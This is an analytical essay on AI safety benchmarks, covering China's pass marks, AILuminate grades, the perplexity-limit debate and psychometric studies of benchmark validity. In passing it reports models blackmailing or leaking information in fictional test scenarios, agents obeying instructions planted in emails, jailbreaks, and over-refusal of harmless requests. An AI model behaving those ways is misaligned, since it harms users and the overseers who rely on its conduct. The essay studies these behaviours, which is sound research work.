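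Nobody has counted the cases in which a test score made the difference, but we can estimate a rough upper limit for sterilisation in the United States. Of the 60,000 people sterilised there, somewhat more than 30,000 were sterilised for mental inferiority. If American boards decided cases without a test as often as those in Alberta and British Columbia, about a third of these people had no IQ on file. That leaves a little over 20,000 whose score could have made the difference. The true number must be well below that, because many had disabilities that a doctor would have diagnosed without a test.

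## Where AI systems are judged safe by a score

Officials in Goddard's time rarely confined or sterilised anyone because of a test score alone, and the authorities that judge AI systems today rarely rely on one score either. Today's authorities differ in how much weight they give a score. In China, a company whose chatbot misses a pass mark can expect regulators to return the chatbot for changes, while the European Union sets no pass mark.

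### China's pass marks

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also assess its safety and file the service with the authorities.

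GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out the tests for that assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It replaced looser arrangements based on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that TC260-003 already called for the same kinds of test. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which offer AI services themselves, helped to draft the new standard.

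The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from inciting people to overthrow the state to promoting terrorism or pornography, so "safe" partly means politically acceptable to the Chinese government. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and health. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

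Providers build three banks of test questions and update them at least once a month. The standard sets these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| What the tester counts | Questions in the bank | Questions in the sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each check |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
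| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

A model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300 questions that it should answer. Some of these questions cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse every question that touches on politics.

A model has to reach every pass mark, so it fails if it refuses only 94 per cent of the questions it should refuse, even with perfect results elsewhere. But the 90 per cent mark covers all 31 risks together. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on terrorism, the minimum for that risk. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and a model that fails only those will score about 97.5 per cent, though it might still fail the refusal test.

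The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before the provider's filters remove anything, so users should see fewer bad answers than the test finds. The standard also contains many requirements unrelated to the model's answers. Providers may not collect training data from a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or harmful. Providers also need a complaints channel, staff to monitor the service and a fresh assessment after every important update. The detailed test methods include a list of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting forbidden content, which the provider updates weekly.

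The standard is formally less binding than it appears from these figures. GB/T 45654-2025 is catalogued as a recommended standard, and the appendix with the question banks and the two refusal rates is "for reference", though the 90 per cent mark is in the main text. CSET's translators think it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

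Regulators also test systems themselves instead of relying only on a company's own score. According to a Guangzhou municipal government guide for local companies, the company submits a safety assessment report, its blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data. It also supplies test accounts with and without its additional content filters. Provincial regulators read the documents and test the system. If they are dissatisfied, the company has to correct the documents or adjust the model and apply again. Once they approve, national regulators carry out a second review and issue a filing number. Lawyers at Fangda Partners add that a generative AI product needs a separate filing for its algorithm, making this a "dual filing" requirement (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

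By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026), the national internet regulator. Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler registration because they run on models that had already been filed. Under the Guangzhou guide, a company can register such an application without submitting a safety assessment report for the application itself.

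The regulator counts the services it approves but not those it rejects, so its figures do not show how often a low score kept a product off the market. It also continues to enforce its rules after approving a service. In July 2026 the law firm Merits & Tree reported in its monthly *人工智能月刊* (2026) that the regulator had acted against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a clean-up campaign. That is over six times the number of services and applications on its lists, so most of these products had presumably not been approved.

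### Published grades and rankings

AILuminate is the best-developed attempt outside China to give AI systems a safety grade. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that also runs speed tests for AI hardware, publishes it. The official test puts 12,000 secret prompts to a chatbot, and developers can practise on another 12,000 public ones. The prompts cover twelve hazards, including violent crime, suicide, weapons of mass destruction, privacy, and bad advice on health or law. A group of AI models then judges whether each reply violates MLCommons' rules.

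MLCommons compares the number of violations with that of a reference system, which it constructs from two open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. It chose the two that did best on the test among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which makes them small by current standards. The last column of this table supposes, for illustration, that the reference system violates the rules in 240 of 12,000 replies:

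| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of replies | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than one and a half times as many | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times as many | More than 720 |

Only the grade "Excellent" has a fixed standard. "Good" means that a chatbot does about as well on these prompts as the best small models, which MLCommons calls "a competitive level of safety" given the state of the art. If MLCommons chose a safer reference system, an unchanged chatbot could drop from "Good" to "Fair".

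When MLCommons launched the benchmark in December 2024, it described the grades as relative and not as an absolute measure of safety, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). It also warned that a model's replies vary from one run to the next. The test consists of single questions and answers, so it leaves out bias, which takes repeated interactions to detect, and harms that develop over a long conversation. A separate draft benchmark measures how much worse a model does when someone tries to get round its safeguards, but MLCommons does not yet name the models tested.

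MLCommons requires a company that advertises its grade to state the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system tested and the date the company looked up the result. These rules make it harder to present a grade from an old, English-language version of the benchmark as a judgment of everything the company sells. But a customer who knows nothing about the benchmark may still remember only the words "Very Good".

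The developers of HELM Safety deny that its average can designate a model as safe, but Stewart and colleagues point out that people often read it as a measurement of safety. They accept that the average can rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. A researcher with time to examine only ten of eighty models could reasonably start from the ranking. But a school that wants a chatbot to respond well to pupils who mention self-harm needs the results on that subject, which the average does not show.

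In 2025 Microsoft added safety to the rankings in the catalogue where its cloud customers choose AI models, alongside quality, cost and speed. Models rank higher for safety if fewer of the harmful requests in HarmBench succeed. The ranking does not set a score at which a model counts as safe, and no regulator acts on it. It could still affect which model a company buys, because customers see it when they are choosing.

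### Regimes that ask for more than a score

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold determines which developers have these additional duties, but it does not measure whether a model is safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. For each model with a presumed systemic risk, the developer writes a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Benchmark scores can support that explanation, but neither the Act nor the code specifies a score that would replace it.

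The leading developers also have their own safety frameworks. These typically name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. The company's own staff judge whether a model has reached a given level of capability, informed by test results. This gives them more discretion than a Chinese provider has with a refusal rate.

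In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it was introducing a stricter form of argument, the safety case. This is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A case for letting an AI system edit a bank's software might include the claims that the system cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would notice sabotage and that staff could stop it in time. A benchmark of harmful requests would support none of these claims. As in Kane's account of validity, the argument is only as good as its weakest claim. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

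So far developers have mostly judged their own arguments, but that is beginning to change in the United States. In September 2026 a group of companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so it is too early to know how demanding the audits will be or whether they will use benchmark scores.

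In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI models, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind. An auditor can ask how a company obtained a score, which models it left out and what it did about the failures, none of which can be learned from a published average. But an audit can become a formality if the company chooses a lenient auditor, and nobody has yet seen how the Illinois audits work in practice.

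### A single yardstick for capability

The most prominent recent proposal for a common number would measure how capable AI systems are. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that his call left open how to measure their speed. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

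A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its perplexity, researchers give it a text not used in its training and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

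Developers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, which they call the loss. In the example, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. OpenAI measures the loss on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

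Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how safe the model is. Developers measure it before they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that perplexity does not estimate how likely a system is to cause harm in use. A model that predicts text well can use that ability to help or to harm, so a better perplexity score is, if anything, a reason for more caution.

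Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a certain milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed shared limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they argue for restricting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under Pachocki's plan, a developer whose model reached a low perplexity would have to show evidence of safety other than the perplexity score.

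Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw serious problems in using it as a limit. It misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good results. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

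| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also argued that developers could shift the figure by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. A limit on loss alone would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to make models more capable. Each company also tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves.

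In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that capability at a given perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov does not know whether it would hold, particularly if a limit left developers with no other way to improve their models.

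These objections apply to using perplexity as the only measure, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed, since he mentioned other measurements too. The disagreement is mainly about how far to rely on perplexity. Kaplan would combine it with measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief reports that he also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and that OpenAI's two essays include no outside check. Without one, only the company reporting a figure could verify it.

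### The case for one number

Despite these problems, people still want a single figure, partly because they have to compare systems. When MLCommons launched AILuminate, it argued that companies were putting AI into their products without any standard way to evaluate its safety (KMWorld, *MLCommons introduces AILuminate*). A buyer may learn less from five developers' 200-page reports, each written to a different plan, than from one test that all five have taken. Peter Mattson of MLCommons told AIwire that he wanted grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". Pachocki made a similar case for perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as wanting a metric to compare developers and inform shared standards.

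Once a benchmark exists, scoring another system also takes little human work, since AI models mark the answers in both HELM Safety and AILuminate. An audit takes weeks or months, and few people have the skills to do one. Terman valued the Binet scale because it, too, took little work to use. Small developers could not afford a full safety case for every model, and an inexpensive test that catches the worst products is better than no test.

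The strongest argument, in my reading of the evidence so far, would be discretion, because the history of mental testing supports it.

A fixed pass mark limits what officials and companies can do. A binding IQ limit of 70 would have protected ten of the people the Alberta Eugenics Board cleared for sterilisation without consent, however poor the test was. Similarly, a Chinese provider whose model refuses 96 per cent of the forbidden questions can cite the standard if an official objects, and a provider whose model refuses only 80 per cent cannot persuade officials to pass it anyway.

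That protection depends on who controls the test. Chinese providers write their own question banks and can choose easier questions, although regulators also run their own tests. If the score were perplexity, each company would choose the text used to measure it. A pass mark removes discretion over the result, but someone still has to decide what goes into the test and how to mark it.

### How common certification by a single score is

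Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass. However, no major government is known to certify AI systems as safe based on one such figure. China comes closest, with numerical pass marks for services offered to the public, but a provider has to meet several of them, submit documents and satisfy two levels of regulators. The European Union and Illinois impose duties on developers but set no passing score.

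MLCommons and Stanford publish single grades or averages, but both say these do not establish that a system is safe. A purchasing department that approves a chatbot because of its "Very Good" grade is still using it as a certificate of safety. There are few public records of such decisions, so this may happen often or hardly at all.

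## What AI safety benchmarks measure

A purchasing department that trusts a grade of "Very Good" assumes that the test behind it measures the kind of safety the department needs. Researchers have begun to check such assumptions with methods psychologists developed for mental tests. They have examined how benchmark makers define what they measure, whether the answers reflect one attribute or several, how much the result depends on the scorer, and whether good safety scores merely show that a model is capable.

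### Definitions and checks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them to 522 with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts select and assess the final set. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Some 53 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others cannot tell a real difference from chance.

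Most of these benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning or programming, and only 8 per cent concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people want. The reviewers' judgements were also fairly rough, as agreement between the first and second readings of 46 papers was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 79 (38 per cent) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In the rest, "harm" may mean whatever the prompt writers took it to mean. In 143 benchmarks (68 per cent), the model answers isolated single messages, which cannot show whether a teenager could wear down a chatbot's first refusal over an hour of conversation. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, so most count a trivial lapse and a catastrophic one each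 as one failure. Of those 36, 14 give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

A benchmark with a vague definition may still measure something useful. To find out, researchers have to look at how models answer it.

### Tests that nearly every model passes

The answers quickly show whether a benchmark still distinguishes between the models tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes saturation as the loss of this ability to distinguish models, often but not always because scores have bunched near the maximum. It cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, most of them tests of ability, in which 29 showed high or very high saturation.

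Stewart and colleagues found the same problem in HELM Safety. Four of its five datasets involve refusing harmful requests, and on three of those (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest) the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 per cent. Only HarmBench, at 67 per cent, still had enough variation to analyse.

When most of the benchmarks in an average are saturated, the remaining one determines the ranking. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks, and GPT-5's average is 0.144 higher than Grok-4's before rounding. HarmBench alone contributes (0.98 − 0.40)/5, or 0.116, which is about four-fifths of the gap. A buyer who chooses GPT-5 for its higher average is therefore relying mainly on its HarmBench score.

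Saturation can also be a good sign. If almost every model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, developers have probably made progress on direct requests of that kind. Evaluators can still use the benchmark to identify a new model that fails, but not to tell which of two good models is better. Benchmark makers can spread the scores out again by writing harder prompts. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark with modernised prompts, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

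### One attribute or several

Stewart and colleagues then asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results on HarmBench. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each test item, and a pass or fail in every cell. It gives each model an ability θ, which here means a tendency to respond safely, and gives each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. The probability that the model passes the item is then

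P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 has an 88 per cent chance of passing it, and a model with an ability of −1 has a 12 per cent chance. If the discrimination were 0.5, the chances would be 62 and 38 per cent, and a pass would be much weaker evidence of the model's ability. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations until the probabilities fit the table as closely as possible.

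If one ability determines all the answers, a model that passes the hard items should usually pass the easy ones too. But if some models do well on one group of items and badly on another, while other models do the reverse, no single ranking of models and items can describe the results. The researcher then has to score each model on two or more abilities, which statisticians call factors.

Adding factors to the formula nearly always improves its fit to the answers it was fitted to, so Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted the formula to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. They did this for five random splits of a table of 81 models and 398 items. They measured the error by log-loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the formula assigned to what the model did. Lower is better, and guessing 50 per cent every time gives 0.69.

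The best one-factor version had a log-loss of 0.322, and a three-factor version had 0.258, which means that the typical probability assigned to the true outcome rose from about 72 to 77 per cent. The three-factor version did better in all five splits. Its factors correspond to three kinds of item in HarmBench: 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

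The copyright items separate from the others for a simple reason. To print the lyrics of a song, a model must have memorised them during training. A model that never memorised them cannot reproduce them, however willing it is, while a model with a better memory has to recognise the request and decline. Passing these items therefore depends largely on what the model remembers, and passing the others depends on whether it refuses. The estimated abilities reflect this. Abilities on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but copyright correlated with these two at only 0.45 and 0.60. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one falls as the other rises.)

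Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items and repeated the analysis. Two factors still predicted better than one in every split, but only slightly. The log-loss was 0.278 against 0.293, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 76 rather than 75 per cent for the observed result. So there is good evidence that HarmBench mixes refusal with memorisation. The evidence that direct and contextual requests measure different things is much weaker, and Stewart and colleagues do not claim to have shown it.

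The mixture can also distort comparisons between companies. On 13 HarmBench items, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability had different chances of passing, which should not happen if the benchmark measures one tendency. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately for each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. Their sample contained just 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and models from one company resemble each other, so this result may not hold for other models.

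In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method used on HarmBench to eight benchmarks, with answers from up to 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for factors that explained the differences between the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47 per cent of those differences, two explained 69 per cent and three 77 per cent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

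The factor for refusal strictness reflects a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Models that scored well on HarmBench also tended to score well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (correlation 0.89). But scores on both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model passes by answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer can therefore raise a model's scores on the first two benchmarks by making it refuse more requests of every kind, and an average over all three would partly hide the drop on OR-Bench-Hard.

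The other two factors are harder to interpret. Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, grouped with the truthfulness benchmark. The factor for contextual harm rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by a program that searches answers for set phrases. They may group together partly because they are scored the same way, not because they measure the same kind of harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three from their data, and that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks group together.

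Another study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found something close to a single attribute. It tested 61 configurations of models from five companies on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. The first factor accounted for 7.4 times as much of the variation as the second. Researchers often treat a ratio above 3 as a sign that one factor dominates. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. Many of the 61 configurations were the same model with different randomness settings, so the study tested far fewer than 61 independent models.

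These results conflict less than they first appear to, because Zhang and colleagues studied only whether models refuse harmful requests, and the other two studies also found strong correlations on that narrower question. Scores no longer reflect a single attribute when a benchmark suite adds memorised text, truthfulness or harmless requests. "Safe", as these suites use the word, is therefore not one measurable tendency, although refusing openly harmful requests may be close to one.

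### The prompts and the scorer

A safety benchmark consists of prompts and a scorer, and two benchmarks can disagree because they differ in either one. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effects of prompts and scorers by combining every set of prompts from five benchmarks with every scorer. All five benchmarks draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI companies, so one might expect them to agree.

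The researchers tested 13 models that anyone can download. Four were ordinary chat models, three were versions whose makers had stripped out the tendency to refuse, and six were versions adapted by further training, some of them for fields such as medicine or finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers marked the same answer. Any difference between scorers therefore came from the marking. This table shows how they judged the answers to the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

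| Scorer taken from | What makes an answer unsafe | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It largely complies with a request that breaks policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | 12% |

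The same models, giving the same answers, look almost entirely unsafe or mostly safe depending on the scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also rated nearly all answers to the other benchmarks' prompts unsafe, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they compared models' ranks.

The researchers calculated how much a model's rate of unsafe answers varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompts and kept the other fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when they changed the scorer and 0.099 when they changed the prompts. The scorer made the bigger difference for 8 of the 13 models. With so few models, this result is only suggestive, as the researchers acknowledge (*p* = 0.05). They also treated each scorer as a single unit made up of an AI judge, instructions, examples and a threshold, so they cannot say which of these had the most effect.

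Many of the disputed answers were in a grey area. For example, a model asked how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information might explain the danger in general terms. A scorer that penalises any substantial explanation marks this answer as unsafe, while one that penalises only usable instructions marks it as safe. The scorers disagree because they define harm differently, not because either is mistaken, and readers cannot tell from a published percentage which definition was used.

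Benchmark scores also depend on the form of the question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without a list of answer options. Without the options, scores were 4.8 percentage points higher on BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the free answers, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scorer. In the same project, identifying refusals by keywords instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

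### Agreement between benchmarks

If two benchmarks both measure how readily a model helps with fraud, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Psychologists call such agreement *convergent* evidence. It is not enough, because two tests can agree for the wrong reason. For example, written examinations in history and chemistry may rank pupils alike because both reward fast handwriting. A tester therefore also needs *discriminant* evidence, which shows that measures of different things agree less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, whose scores should converge and whose pattern of correlations should also distinguish mathematics from other abilities.

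Khan and Hadfield-Menell made this comparison for ten categories of harm. For each category, they calculated how well different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the 13 models, and how well that category agreed with the other categories inside the same benchmark. If the labels mean what they say, the first figure should be higher:

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
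|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Four of the ten categories passed: fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm. Their margins were 0.03 or less, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The high correlations in both columns are more informative. A model that refuses to help with fraud usually refuses to help with malware too, much as Zhang and colleagues found. Part of this agreement probably comes from the stripped-down models, which fail nearly everything and so raise all the correlations.

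A model's privacy rank depended far more on which benchmark the researchers used than on anything the privacy benchmarks had in common. A company that reports a good score on one of them therefore has little reason to expect a good score on another. Part of the reason may be that two sets of prompts labeled "privacy" can contain quite different requests.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a good example of convergent evidence among benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Its safety scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The two tests use different prompts and scoring procedures, and the correlation held after the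 researchers adjusted for the models' general knowledge. However, they tested only 19 models, and the plausible range for the correlation ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests also concern helping with harmful requests, so their agreement supports a claim about that behaviour, not about safety in general.

Correlations between safety benchmarks can mislead when few models are tested. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in the records of other agents. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, AgentHarm seemed to conflict with R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly recognised. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

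### Safety or general ability

A high safety score might also show only that a model is good at tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to examine this systematically. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. The score was the weighted average that captured as much as possible of the difference between the models, about 71 per cent. They then checked whether the models came in the same order on various safety benchmarks, after arranging every scale so that higher meant safer:

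| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text contains the answer | Reading the answer off correctly | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text does not | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by people | Refusing | −0.31 |
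| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They called it "safetywashing" to present a more capable model as a safer one based on scores on such benchmarks. The two halves of BBQ show how easily this can happen, because they share a name and a subject but only one behaves like a reading test.

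A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure something relevant to safety. A chatbot that knows the correct dose of a medicine is safer for a patient than one that guesses, and it is also more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties matter, but argue that they will improve anyway as models grow, and that safety researchers should work on problems that will not. Their finding therefore weakens a company's claim that its safety work produced a higher TruthfulQA score, but does less to weaken the claim that users will encounter fewer falsehoods. A low or negative correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since one that produced random numbers would not correlate with capability at all.

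The models in that study are now old, and later work has found more mixed results. Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge with two examinations, MMLU and GPQA, and compared it with three kinds of behaviour in about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more were better at completing retail service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But they were also more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe conduct. Knowledge was almost unrelated to resisting jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.08. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the group to about 40 models, the correlation with safe conduct in the fictional scenarios changed to −0.16 and the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose to 0.34, which suggests that neither is stable across AI models.

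The answer can even depend on which statistic a benchmark reports. On R-Judge, knowledge as measured by MMLU correlated at 0.71 with accuracy averaged over unsafe and harmless records, but at only 0.16 with accuracy on the harmless ones. R-Judge's official score, F1, has a further flaw. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" thus has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and its F1 is

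2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

That is better than five of the 21 real models, although it involves no judgement at all.

By contrast, AgentHarm can overstate a model's safety, because it counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tries to carry it out and fails. Of the 18 models tested on all three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm result, although it is a small model with one of the lowest GPQA scores. Some of its apparent safety may be an inability to complete the tasks, which better tools could change.

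*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages each. Across the 100 combinations, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (correlation −0.47). This could be because some models are both abler and safer than others, or because all models are both abler and safer in some languages. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation fell to −0.03. A model that is unusually good at German, given its overall ability, is therefore barely more likely to resist attacks in German. This does not mean that abler models are no safer overall, because the subtraction removed the average differences between models.

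Together, the studies suggest that capability strongly affects scores on benchmarks that test knowledge or judgment, and has a weaker and less predictable effect on benchmarks that test refusal. An average of the two kinds will rise somewhat as models become more capable, even if they become no more likely to refuse.

### What an average can be used for

Two real models show how much an average can conceal. One of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues ran, InjecAgent, tests whether an agent obeys instructions that a stranger has planted in the material it reads, such as an email telling it to forward private files. Compare the results with those on AgentHarm, again with 1 as the safest score:

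| Model | Resists planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Does not complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.600 |

The average score gives a buyer little basis for choosing between the Llama model and GPT-4o-mini. But a law firm whose agent reads emails from outsiders, and whose staff are unlikely to make harmful requests, should worry more about planted instructions and avoid the Llama model. A company that offers an agent to anonymous members of the public has more reason to worry about GPT-4o-mini, since some users will ask for harmful things.

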